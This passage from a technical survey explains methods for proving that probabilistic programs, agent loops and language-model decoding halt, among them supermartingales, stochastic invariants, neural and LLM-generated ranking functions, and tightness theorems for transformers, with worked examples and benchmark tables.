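4. For a fixed i, R(i, m) approaches 0 as m grows. To see this, choose any δ > 0. There is a k such that, under every scheduler, the program halts within k steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It can reach only finitely many states in k steps, so the probability of ever getting beyond the highest-numbered of them is at most δ.
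5. No single R can serve as V, because R never exceeds 1 while U has no limit. Adding up R for every m may give infinity, as it does for the subtask loop. So choose a sparse sequence m₁, m₂, m₃, … in which m_j is the smallest number such that R(i, m_j) ≤ 1/2^j for all i up to j. For the subtask loop, m_j = j·2^j, and the sequence begins 2, 8, 24, 64.
6. Let V(i) = R(i, m₁) + R(i, m₂) + R(i, m₃) + …. This sum is finite, because from the i-th term onwards the terms are at most 1/2^i, 1/2^(i+1) and so on. It is also at least J for every state numbered m_J or higher, so only finitely many states lie below any ceiling. Among finitely many states, U has a largest value and the chance of lowering it has a smallest one, which is positive.

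For the subtask loop, this gives V(1) = ln 2, or about 0.69. V is about 2.7 for ten subtasks and 7.9 for 1,000. It grows roughly like the logarithm of n, much more slowly than the simpler V = n, but either function can be used to prove that the loop halts.

The theorem states that the rule is "relatively complete", which means that suitable functions U and V always exist, but a given set of axioms may not be strong enough to prove that they satisfy the rule's conditions. The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so they require a proof. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that one can write U, V and the set of reachable states as formulas of arithmetic, which use addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there is". If V(s) is irrational, the formula specifies which rational numbers lie below it. Checking the certificate then means proving a finite number of arithmetical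 statements. For suitable U and V these statements are true, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent, computer-checkable system of axioms for arithmetic proves every true arithmetical statement.

The construction also doesn't provide a way to find a proof automatically. Calculating R requires knowing how likely the program is to reach arbitrarily distant states, and step 4 assumes that the program halts with probability 1, which is what the proof is supposed to show. Trying every possible formula for U and V fails too, because no algorithm can tell which arithmetical statements are true. The hardness of AST means that no other construction could remove this obstacle for all programs. Majumdar lists automation as a question for further research in a talk about this work, *Reasoning About Almost-Sure Termination*.

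The researchers who proposed the 2018 rule believed it was incomplete, although nobody had found a halting program that it failed on. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana used their construction to prove that this rule is relatively complete too. Suppose that no two states have the same V. Then V must change whenever the state does, and since V does not rise on average, any step that can change the state must have at least one outcome that lowers V. Only finitely many states have V below any given bound, so among them there is a smallest drop and a smallest chance of a drop, which provide d and ρ. The V constructed above may have the same value in several states, so Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana first replace it with ln(1 + V), which creates strict average decreases, and then use this slack to shift the values slightly so that no two are equal.

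### The random walk in two dimensions

A fair walk in the plane starts at (1, 1), moves one unit north, south, east or west with equal probability, and halts at (0, 0). George Pólya proved in 1921 that it halts with probability 1, and that the corresponding walk in three dimensions may never halt. A proof by supermartingale was much harder to find. The distance |x| + |y| does not work as V, because it rises by 1/2 on average from a point on an axis, where three of the four moves increase it. McIver and colleagues used a 1952 theorem of Foster's to show that a suitable V exists, but they had no formula for it.

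Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana gave an explicit proof. Their U is |x| + |y|, which every step lowers with probability at least 1/4. In their 2024 preprint, V is √ln(1 + r), where r is the straight-line distance from the origin. This formula needs a small correction because a step from (1, 1) raises V on average, from about 0.939 to about 0.958. Majumdar's talk instead uses √ln(x² + y²), which is 0 at the four points next to the origin, even though the walk is still running there.

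Adding 3 to the formula from the talk everywhere except at the origin solves the problem. V is then 0 at the origin and 3 + √ln(x² + y²) elsewhere. At (1, 0), for example, V is 3 and its average after the next step is 2.96, because one of the four moves leads to the origin, where V is 0. Farther out, √ln(x² + y²) already falls slightly on average. For any bound, V is below it at only finitely many points, so the condition linking V to U also holds.

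The completeness theorem applies to programs in which every choice, random or nondeterministic, has finitely many options. A language model's choice of the next token fits this description, and so does a tool result of limited length. The theorem does not cover programs that sample from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, and it is still unknown whether any rule is relatively complete for those. The 2024 paper also has rules for programs that halt with a probability below 1, and the next section describes these rules.

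### Guaranteeing termination through types

Restricting how people write programs can also avoid the search for V. Many programming languages give each piece of code a type, a description of its inputs and results that software can check before the program runs. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)* (Heijltjes, 2026) presents a language whose types also record the probability of each way a piece of code can end.

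Suppose the body of a loop ends with "heads" with probability 1/2, "tails" with probability 1/4 and "repeat" with probability 1/4, and the loop runs the body again after each "repeat". The typing rule removes "repeat" and divides the other probabilities by 1 − 1/4, so the loop ends with "heads" with probability 2/3 and "tails" with probability 1/3. In general, if the probability of repeating is q, the rule divides by 1 − q, and it applies only if q is less than 1. The sum of the probabilities in a program's type is a lower bound on its probability of halting, so the program is AST if they add up to 1.

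Programs built only from random choices, branches and this kind of loop are equivalent to finite-state Markov chains. An algorithm can work out their types, and if the probabilities in a program's type add up to 1, its expected running time is finite. The full language also has functions that take other functions as inputs. Heijltjes gives an example of a program in this language that halts with probability 1 but has an infinite expected running time, so the types can certify some programs that have no ranking supermartingale.

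The main restriction is that the probabilities in a type are fixed regardless of the input. An agent loop that ends on each pass with probability 0.1, whatever has happened before, would satisfy the typing rule. The subtask loop, written with a counter n, would not, because a pass ends it with probability p when one subtask is open and probability zero when more are open.

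## Bounds on the probability of halting, 2017 to 2026

At p = 0.4, the subtask loop tends to add subtasks faster than it closes them, so it is not AST. It still halts with probability 67% if it starts with one subtask, 13% with five and 1.7% with ten. An agent that runs forever once in a million runs is not AST either, but many users would accept it. For such programs, a bound on the probability of halting is more useful than knowing only whether they are AST.

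### The subtask loop at p = 0.4

The figure of 1.7% comes from the function f(n) = (2/3)^n. If n subtasks are open, the average value of f after the next pass is

0.4 · (2/3)^(n−1) + 0.6 · (2/3)^(n+1) = (2/3)^n · (0.6 + 0.4) = (2/3)^n,

so f keeps its expected value from pass to pass. It is 1 when the loop has halted and positive otherwise. After any number of passes, the runs that have halted therefore contribute their whole probability to the average of f, and the other runs contribute something positive. The average is still f(10), so the probability of halting is at most (2/3)^10 = 1,024/59,049, or about 1.7%.

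To show that the probability is no lower than this, one needs another fact about f. The constant function f = 1 also keeps its expected value and equals 1 at a halt, and it obviously doesn't prove that every program halts. The difference is that (2/3)^n shrinks towards zero in the runs that continue. Suppose one stops the loop when it has either no subtasks or N of them, and let h be the probability that it reaches zero first. Then

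h + (1 − h) · (2/3)^N = (2/3)^10.

As N grows, (2/3)^N vanishes and h approaches (2/3)^10, so this is the exact probability of halting.

For any program, if a non-negative function never rises on average and is at least 1 in every halted state, its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of halting. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana state this as a rule in their 2024 preprint and claim that it is relatively complete. The claim fails for programs with nondeterministic choices. They define a program's halting probability as the lowest that any scheduler can force, but their rule requires the function not to rise whichever option the scheduler picks, so it bounds the highest probability instead. For example, a program that makes one nondeterministic choice, between halting and looping forever, has a halting probability of 0 by their definition, yet the rule can't prove any bound below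 1. Requiring the function not to rise for at least one option would repair the rule.

### Invariants that usually hold

Lower bounds matter more to someone who wants an agent to stop. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, noticed that earlier methods used ranking supermartingales, which take probabilities into account, but supported them with invariants that must hold on every run, however unlikely. Their example is a random walk that starts at 10, drifts down while it is at most 100 and drifts up above that. The walk can reach any height, so no ordinary invariant can exclude values above 100, but the probability of reaching them is below 1 in 100,000.

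An agent could have the same weakness. Suppose it closes a subtask with probability 0.6 while fewer than 30 are open, but with probability 0.4 once there are 30 or more, because the list leaves no room in the prompt for anything else. This loop isn't AST, but it halts about 99.98% of the time when it starts with ten subtasks.

A stochastic invariant is a set of states and a number b such that, under every scheduler, a run leaves the set with probability at most b. It can bound the probability of halting from above or from below. If the set contains no halted state, a run must leave it to halt, so the program halts with probability at most b. If, with probability 1, every run either halts or leaves the set, the program halts with probability at least 1 − b.

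For the overloaded agent, the natural set is n < 30. Inside it, V = n falls by 0.2 on average, so with probability 1 the list eventually either empties or reaches 30. We still need to find b.

### Two ways to bound the chance of leaving

Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić calculated b with a repulsing supermartingale. For a set C that runs should avoid, this is a function that is non-negative inside C and falls on average outside it, so a run that starts at a negative value tends to move away from C. For the overloaded agent, C is n ≥ 30 and the function is n − 30, which starts at −20 and falls by 0.2 per pass on average. For a run to reach C on pass t, the function must be 20 + 0.2t above its expected value. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability of this for each t, and adding these bounds gives a b of about 65%. The true probability of reaching 30 is about 0.03%.

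If C is the set of halted states, a repulsing supermartingale can refute AST. For the loop at p = 0.4, the function is −n. Adding up the same kind of bounds limits the probability of halting to about 3 in 10 billion when 100 subtasks are open. When ten are open, the total is above 1, so it is uninformative. But the loop can get from ten to 100, so it isn't AST. The true probability of halting from 100 is even smaller, about 2.5 in a billion billion. Repulsing supermartingales can also show that a program has an infinite expected running time. Combined with ranking supermartingales, they can show that a program that never halts eventually stays within some desired set of states.

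In *Sound and Complete Certificates for Quantitative Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2022) point out that the bounds from repulsing supermartingales need not be tight and that some stochastic invariants have no repulsing supermartingale. They instead use a non-negative function f that never rises on average, as in the upper-bound rule. The set of states where f is below 1 is a stochastic invariant, with b equal to the starting value of f. Every stochastic invariant has such a function, because the worst-case probability of leaving the set, as a function of the current state, meets these conditions.

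For the overloaded agent, let f(n) = (3/2)^(n−30) when n is below 30, and 1 otherwise. While n is below 30, the expected value of f stays the same from one iteration to the next, and f starts at (3/2)^(−20), or 0.03%. The loop therefore halts with probability at least 99.97%. If f is still 1 from 30 upwards but a solver can use only linear formulas below 30, its best choice is f(n) = 2n/61, which starts at 20/61 and so proves only that the loop halts with probability at least 67%.

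A linear function gives a better bound when the program starts far from the region where halting is at risk. In the worked example of Chatterjee and colleagues, a walk x starts at 0, halts below 0 and moves by a random amount between −1 and 0.5. When x is 100 or more, a scheduler may add a second random amount between −1 and 2. The function f = (x + 1)/100, used for x below 99, proves that the walk halts with probability at least 99%.

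Their software searches for f and the ranking supermartingale at the same time. Searching for one after the other could fail, because many stochastic invariants are useless for proving termination. The set of all states, for example, is a stochastic invariant with b = 0, but it may contain regions where no ranking supermartingale exists. The joint search takes more computation than the linear programs described earlier, because its constraints contain products of unknown coefficients. A user can set a target for b or let the software find the smallest value it can prove.

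### A counterexample and a repair

Under the 2022 rule for lower bounds, a program halts with probability at least 1 − b if it has a stochastic invariant with bound b such that, with probability 1, every run halts or leaves the invariant. Chatterjee and colleagues stated that the rule is complete as well as sound, so any program that halts with probability at least 1 − b would have such an invariant.

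Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana found a program that has none. It halts with probability 1/2, and it can halt within two steps from every state it can reach. The rule fails in the same way for the subtask loop at p = 0.4, where the reason is easier to see.

Proving the exact value, (2/3)^10, requires a set of states that runs leave with probability at most 1 − (2/3)^10. The rule also requires runs that never halt to leave the set, and these alone have probability 1 − (2/3)^10. Halting runs can therefore leave only with probability zero. But for every n there is some chance that the list grows to length n and then shrinks to nothing, so the set must contain every state. No run can then leave it, which violates the requirement that the 98.3% of runs that never halt must leave.

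Smaller sets satisfy the rule, but they prove slightly lower bounds on the halting probability. With the set n < N, a run that reaches N counts as a failure even if it would have returned and halted. The lower bound is 1.51% for n < 15, 1.70% for n < 20 and 1.7336% for n < 30. The exact probability is 1.7342%, which no single set attains.

The repaired rule requires a stochastic invariant for every whole number k ≥ 1, instead of a single one. The invariant for k must have bound b + 1/k, and runs must halt or leave it with probability 1. The program then halts with probability at least 1 − b − 1/k for every k, and so with probability at least 1 − b.

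Such a family always exists because, for each k, there is a number of steps within which the program halts with probability at least 1 − b − 1/k, whatever the scheduler does. The program can reach only finitely many states in that many steps, and the original rule is complete for programs with finitely many states. In the subtask loop, the sets n < N form a suitable family, and the equation for h above applies to all of them.

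The 2022 proof had already constructed a family of this kind, but then took the intersection of all the sets to get a single invariant. For the subtask loop, the sets n < N grow with N, so their intersection is the smallest of them, which has the weakest bound. Their union is no better, because it contains every state.

The mistake affected only the claim that a suitable invariant always exists. Lower bounds proved with the old rule still hold, because any such proof also satisfies the new rule, with the same set for every k. The 2015 rule for nested loops was a more serious mistake because it was unsound, and it went uncorrected for four years.

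A misprint can also make a rule unsound. The 2024 preprint's restatement of the 2022 rule requires the starting value of f to be at least b, although the preprint's own definition correctly has "at most". Under the misprinted rule, the constant function f = 1 would prove that every program halts with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Software that checks certificates against an unsound rule will accept such a false certificate every time. Anyone who relies on certificates therefore also has to check the rule's soundness proof, preferably with a proof assistant, but only once per rule.

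### Disproving termination by counting copies

For ordinary rewriting systems, tools usually disprove termination by finding a loop, which is a term that can turn into something containing a copy of itself. When a system makes random choices, finding a loop proves very little about termination. The subtask loop can be written as a rewriting system in which g(g(g(0))) represents three open subtasks. Its only rule replaces g(x) with x with probability p, and with g(g(x)) otherwise. Since g(g(x)) contains the original g(x), the system has a loop, but at p = 0.6 its expected running time is finite.

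*Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (Kassing, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that rewrites a term for a few steps and computes the average number of copies of the original term in the results. If the average is more than 1, the system is not AST. If it is exactly 1, the system is not PAST, though it may still be AST. In the subtask loop, g(x) leaves no copies with probability p and two copies otherwise, an average of 2(1 − p). This is 1.2 at p = 0.4, which refutes AST, and 1 at p = 0.5, which refutes PAST. At p = 0.6 it is 0.8, and the test is inconclusive.

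The proof embeds a random walk in the rewriting process. The walk's position is the number of copies still available, and each round uses up one copy and adds any new ones that appear. If the walk has a chance of never reaching zero, the rewriting system has a chance of never halting. A scheduler picks which part of the term to rewrite next, and disproving termination requires only one scheduler under which the system might run forever, so the method can use whichever order is convenient.

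The copies must not interfere with one another. For example, suppose a rule replaces g(g(x)) by x with probability 1/3 and by g(g(g(x))) with probability 2/3. The second result contains two copies of g(g(x)), but they share the middle g, and rewriting the inner one may leave a single g, which matches nothing. Only one copy therefore counts, and the average is 2/3. Counting both would give 4/3 and wrongly refute AST, since the system is AST. Kassing and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest number of copies that don't overlap, in time that grows with the square of the term's size.

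Some systems never make a second copy of the whole term. One example replaces f(g(x)) by f(x) with probability 1/3 and by f(g(g(x))) with probability 2/3. There is always exactly one f, but the number of g's beneath it can grow. A second version of the method counts these layers, provided that every possible outcome keeps the f.

Kassing and colleagues added both versions to AProVE, an automatic termination prover, and ran it on 158 rewriting systems with a limit of 30 seconds each. They took 138 of the systems from the database of an annual termination competition and added 20 that are not AST or not PAST.

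| Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 70 | 24 | 64 |
| PAST | 31 | 49 | 78 |

A simpler test, which requires a copy of the original term in every possible outcome, disproved each property for only 8 systems. Before these additions, AProVE could disprove AST or PAST only for non-random systems, where every probability is 1. It disproved AST for few systems partly because most of the competition's systems are AST, since researchers had collected them to test methods for proving termination. Even among the 20 added systems, AProVE disproved AST for only 8 and PAST for 14.

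## Certificates found by neural networks and language models, 2021 to 2026

A template search fails if no function of the chosen shape is a certificate. Here is a short program on which every linear template fails:

```
while red > 0 or blue > 0:
    with probability 0.01:  red := red - 1
    otherwise:              blue := blue - 1
```

*Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2021) describes a loop in which a collector wants a certain number of red and blue marbles but finds a red one only once in a hundred tries. The variables red and blue count the marbles of each colour still needed. Their sum falls by 1 on every pass, but it has no lower bound, because the collector keeps picking up blue marbles after there are enough. While either variable is positive, the other can be any number, so the only linear functions that stay non-negative are constants.

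The function V = max(red, 0) + max(blue, 0) works because it is never negative and falls by at least 0.01 on average with each pass. The smallest average drop occurs when only red marbles are missing. With ten of each colour still to find, V bounds the average number of passes at 20/0.01 = 2,000. The weighted version, 100 · max(red, 0) + max(blue, 0)/0.99, gives a bound of about 1,010, close to the true average of about 1,000.

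The units of a common type of neural network compute terms like max(blue, 0). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with 0. A network with two such units can represent V, and nobody has to specify in advance where V bends.

### Guessing from samples, checking against the code

Checking that a function is a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) used this fact for ordinary Java programs. Its software recorded some runs of a program, trained a small neural network so that its output decreased along those runs, and then used a solver to check whether the output decreases on every possible run. On 110 programs from established collections, it proved termination for 84 on average, compared with 98 for AProVE. On 14 more programs, in a set named "nuTerm_advantage" after the new tool, it proved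 termination for 13 and AProVE for three.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy adapted the method to randomized programs with a single loop. Their software goes through these steps:

1. Sample. From some state, run the loop body several times with fresh random numbers and record where each pass ends. Move on to one of the resulting states and do the same there.
2. Train. Adjust the weights of a small network V until, at each recorded state, the average of V over the recorded next states is lower than V by at least ε. V is a sum of squares or of terms like max(blue, 0), so it can't be negative.
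3. Round. Training may end with a weight of 0.003 where the proof needs exactly 0, so try many rounded versions of the network (80 to 120 in the main experiments).
4. Check. Work out the exact expected value of V after one pass from the program's text. Then use an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution, to look for a state where the loop is still running but V does not fall by ε on average.
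5. Finish or repeat. If there is no such state, V is a ranking supermartingale. If the solver finds one, sample new runs from it and train again.

The training penalty for each state is ln(1 + e^x), where x is the amount by which the state misses its target. The penalty grows the further a state misses its target but levels off near zero for states that beat it, so a large decrease in one state can't make up for the lack of a decrease in another.

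Only step 4 turns the guess into a proof. Suppose that p = 0.5 in the subtask loop, so n stays level on average, and that the software takes ten samples from a state. In 38% of such sets of ten, the agent closes at least six subtasks, so n appears to fall on average. The solver uses the exact probabilities, which give an average change of 0, so it rejects V = n.

Abate and colleagues ran their software ten times on each of 30 programs. For each of the 18 programs taken from earlier work, it found a certificate in at least eight runs, typically in 2 to 40 seconds. Three existing tools usually took less than half a second on the programs they could handle, but none could prove termination for the other 12 programs, which Abate and colleagues had added to show what their method could do. Their software succeeded on each of these in at least nine runs.

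The networks were tiny, each with a single layer of units between input and output. The slowest to train, for a program that collects three colours, had three units and took 78 seconds because six of its nine weights had to be zero. Abate and colleagues supplied the formulas for the expected values by hand, along with invariants where the loop condition alone was too weak. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* trains one network to act as both invariant and ranking function for systems that run continuously and respond to their surroundings.

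Sampling works badly when rare events matter. The method started to fail once the chance of a red marble dropped below 1 in 128, because too few of the sampled passes contained one. Rare events could also matter a great deal in an agent. Suppose p = 0.6, but one pass in 10,000 also opens 5,000 subtasks at once. This adds 0.5 to the average change, so the list grows instead of shrinking, yet 1,000 sampled passes would miss the event 90% of the time. The exact calculation in step 4 would reveal the problem in a program, where the probability can be read from the text, but a language model has no such text.

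### Trained controllers and the cost of checking

The same method can certify a machine that a neural network controls. The state consists of real numbers, such as an angle and a speed, and each step combines the controller's output with random noise. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used ranking supermartingales to prove that such systems settle into a stable region and to bound the time they take. *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) trained the controller and the certificate together, so that a failed check could improve both.

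These methods check the certificate V on a grid of points. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, explain how checking finitely many points can cover a continuous space. Suppose moving the state by a distance τ changes the expected fall in V by at most K·τ. If V falls by more than K·τ on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at every state within τ of that point. A larger K therefore requires a finer grid.

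Requiring a higher probability makes K larger. Badings and colleagues want to prove that a system reaches its goal before it enters an unsafe region, with probability at least ρ. Their certificate is at most 1 at the start, falls on average, and is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region. The chance of entering the unsafe region first is therefore at most 1 − ρ, by the same argument that gives upper bounds on the probability of halting. For ρ = 99.9999%, the certificate has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, which makes it very steep. Its natural logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They were able to certify probabilities this high by training networks to represent the logarithm and by estimating K more tightly.

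The number of variables is harder to deal with. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 10 billion for five. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use far fewer cells by splitting only those where the conditions still fail. They also build the check into the training. For each cell they compute bounds on the network's output and penalize the worst violation that those bounds allow, so once the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere. They measured the cost on a standard test system that exists for any number of variables, with ρ = 95%:

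| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

A 2025 method used for comparison ran out of memory at three variables. In the same work, it took almost 23 hours to train a controller and its certificate together for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with three state variables, as it goes from near hover to forward flight.

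In the table, each extra variable multiplies the time by about 20 on average. At that rate, ten variables would take more than 10,000 years. For a ten-variable system, Kong and colleagues instead tested the conditions at a million random states, which took about a minute and a half. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with near certainty, the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states, weighted by how likely the sampling was to pick them.

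That doesn't prove the system reaches its goal, since every run may have to pass through the states where the conditions fail. Suppose the toy agent gets stuck forever whenever exactly five subtasks are open. The function V = n then violates its condition in just one state, but an agent that starts with ten subtasks will never finish.

Systems made of many similar parts can be easier to certify. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) studies platoons of vehicles. Training and checking a certificate from scratch did not finish for 30 vehicles, but a certificate for three vehicles also worked for 30 and for 300 with no extra checking, because the larger platoons repeat the structure of the small one.

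A language model agent is far outside the range of these methods. Its state includes the whole history, so if each token counts as one variable, a history of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 variables. Grids also suit text poorly because they depend on similar states behaving similarly, and deleting the word "not" from an instruction can reverse what the agent does. The methods could handle a simplified description of the agent's loop with three or four numbers, such as open subtasks, turns left and money spent, but somebody would then have to show that the description is accurate.

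### When the value function is the proof

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller (or policy) by rewarding it, often produces something close to a certificate as a by-product. Many versions estimate a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state. A reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its size, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the reward is for reaching a goal, the value rises on average as the goal gets closer, so a constant minus the value falls on average.

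Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, worked out when this function is a valid certificate. In the case of halting, the reward is 0 while the program runs and 1 per step after it has halted. If T is the number of steps left, the value of a state is E(γ^T)/(1 − γ), and the certificate is

W = 1/(1 − γ) − E(γ^T)/(1 − γ).

W is never negative, because γ^T is at most 1. Each step before the halt brings the rewards one step closer, so W falls by E(γ^(T−1)) on average.

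For the subtask loop with p = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, W is about 36.5 when ten subtasks are open, and the next pass lowers it by 0.64 on average. But this average decrease shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer, so it has no fixed positive lower bound ε, and W is not a ranking supermartingale for this loop even though V = n is. No choice of γ would help, because W can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, while the expected running time, 5n, grows without limit.

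The theorem therefore assumes that the expected time to the goal has a single upper bound that holds from every relevant state. If the list can hold at most 20 subtasks, the expected number of passes is at most 100 from any state, and W falls by at least 0.99^99, or about 0.37, per pass. For a list that starts with ten subtasks, this gives an upper bound of about 99 expected passes, twice the bound that V = n gives.

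The theorem also covers many other requirements, such as returning to a region again and again. For some of these, the reward depends on which sets of states the policy never leaves, and computing those sets is usually unrealistic. A second version of the theorem defines the reward from the requirement alone. It gives penalties in undesirable states and rewards in desirable ones, and applies the discount only there. For halting, the two versions produce the same certificate up to a constant.

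Abate, Contro and colleagues ran their experiments in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, in which a third of all attempted moves slip sideways. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't, and computed the value functions exactly. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, whose probabilities of success ranged from 2% to 83%.

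These results confirm the theorem, but existing software can compute the probabilities directly in a maze this small. The method would be more useful in systems too large for that, where training yields only an estimate of the value function. Small errors in the estimate could then make the check fail. In the subtask loop with at most 20 subtasks, values lie between 0 and 100, and errors of up to 0.18 are harmless because two of them together can't cancel a fall of 0.37, but larger errors might. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* leaves neural networks and continuous state spaces for future work. It also notes that a certificate that passes the check is valid even if nobody can verify the theorem's assumptions.

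### Ranking functions written by language models

Language models can propose certificates too. The main results so far concern ordinary programs, which make no random choices. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, present RAINFALL, a tool for C programs with a single loop, such as this one:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x - y
    y := y + 1
```

If y starts at −50, x grows at first. But y eventually becomes positive, and x falls from then on. A proof can use two functions in turn, −y until y becomes positive and x after that.

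RAINFALL inserts four blanks into the program. The language model fills them with code that computes the ranking functions before and after each pass, and with assertions that they fall as required. The tool then checks three things:

- the original code is unchanged;
- the assertions include every condition in the definition of a ranking function;
- no run can violate the assertions, which the verifier UAutomizer has to prove.

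If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the reason back to the language model, which can revise its answer up to five times.

In one faulty reply for the program above, the model replaces x − y with x − 1 and gives a correct proof for the altered program. Another reply omits the condition that x must fall in the second phase. A third uses x − 2 instead of x, and UAutomizer finds the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, where x − 2 is negative but the loop is still running. On a set of 170 programs, the three checks caught 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively.

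Li and colleagues compared RAINFALL with other tools on 358 programs that halt:

| Tool | Source of the proof | Programs proved |
|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | Language model, with feedback from failed checks | 333 |
| LOOPY | Language model, without such feedback | 314 |
| PROTON | Symbolic search, then a small language model | 311 |
| UAutomizer | Symbolic search | 283 |
| AProVE | Symbolic search | 282 |

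PROTON had won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition. Its own billion-parameter language model proved only 15 programs alone. RAINFALL and LOOPY both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. RAINFALL proved 333 programs, 302 with the model's first answer and 31 after revisions. Together, RAINFALL and PROTON proved 346.

Of the 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek, 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 138 with Qwen-Plus. The average cost per program ranged from 1.5 cents with DeepSeek to 29 cents with Claude. DeepSeek failed on nine programs, at least three of them only because UAutomizer needed more than its 60-second limit to confirm a correct answer.

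All 358 programs are public, so the language models may have seen some of them in training. If so, the success rate on new programs could be lower, but the 333 proofs would still be correct. As long as the checker is sound and the source of a guess can't alter the program, the conditions or the checker, a bad guess can only waste time, whether it comes from an expert, a neural network or a language model trained to deceive. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same division between a proof rule and the function that satisfies it, where training can supply the function.

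RAINFALL's last check would not work for randomized programs, because its assertions require a fall on every pass. A version for randomized programs would have to compute expected values from the program's text, as the software for the marble program does.

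## Whether language models and agent loops halt, 2020 to 2026

An agent loop can run forever because a single reply never ends, or because the harness keeps calling the model after each reply ends. Mathematicians have good theorems about single replies, but these theorems guarantee very little about agents.

### When a single reply ends

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The reply ends when the software picks a special end-of-text token. For a fixed prompt, sampling a reply is a probabilistic program without nondeterministic choices:

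```
repeat:
    compute the probability of every possible next token
    draw a token at random and append it
until the token is the end-of-text token
```

A language model is tight if it produces a finite text with probability 1, which makes it AST as a program. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple model that isn't tight. It first writes heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, it always writes heads again. After tails, it either stops or writes tails again, with equal probability. It therefore has a probability of 1/2 of writing heads forever.

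That model fails because the end-of-text token sometimes has probability zero. Suppose instead that the token's probability is at least some fixed ξ > 0 after every possible text. The probability that the model is still writing after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which approaches zero, so the model is tight. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues use this argument in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). A ranking supermartingale also bounds the expected length. Let V be 1/ξ while the model is writing and 0 once the text has ended. Each token ends the text with probability at least ξ, so V falls by at least ξ · (1/ξ) = 1 on average, and the expected length is at most 1/ξ tokens.

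A language model can have a positive probability of ending at every token and still have some chance of running forever. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that ends its text after t tokens with probability 1/(e^t + 1). This probability starts at 50%, then drops to 27%, 12% and 5%, and it keeps falling so fast that the network produces a finite text only about 70% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in a loop by McIver and colleagues from an earlier section, the model is tight, meaning that it ends with probability 1, but the expected length of its text is infinite.

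In general, let p_t be the probability that the text ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended before. A model is tight if and only if some p_t equals 1 or the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. The probability of getting past step k is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this product is at most exp(−(p₁ + … + p_k)), which approaches zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the terms after some step add up to less than 1/2. The factors after that step then multiply to more than 1/2, so the text has a positive chance of never ending unless some earlier p_t is 1.

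Du and colleagues proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The proof shows that a suitable ξ exists:

1. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vocabulary is finite, so these vectors all lie in some bounded region.
2. Each layer takes weighted averages of vectors and applies continuous functions to them. An average of vectors can't lie outside the region they span, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region into another one.
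3. After a fixed number of layers, the vectors therefore still lie in a bounded region, and the same region works for texts of any length.
4. The network uses the last vector to give every token a score, so the scores are bounded too. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With bounded scores, the end-of-text token always gets at least some fixed probability ξ > 0.

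The argument fails for some older recurrent networks, which update a single vector with each new token. The number of updates grows with the text, so the vector's entries may grow too. The network that ends only 70% of its texts is one of these.

### Why the guarantee is weak

The theorem doesn't give a value for ξ, which could be tiny. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and, after some text, every other token scores 30 points higher than the end-of-text token. Its probability is then 1/(1 + 99,999 · e^30), or about 1 in 10^18. If this is the worst case, the expected length is at most about 10^18 tokens. Generating that many at 100 tokens per second would take more than 300 million years. A computer also stores probabilities with limited precision, so it may round a very small one to zero, and then the theorem no longer applies.

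The theorem also assumes that the software draws from all the tokens. Many decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next token, leave out the unlikely ones:

- greedy decoding always takes the most probable token;
- top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens;
- nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

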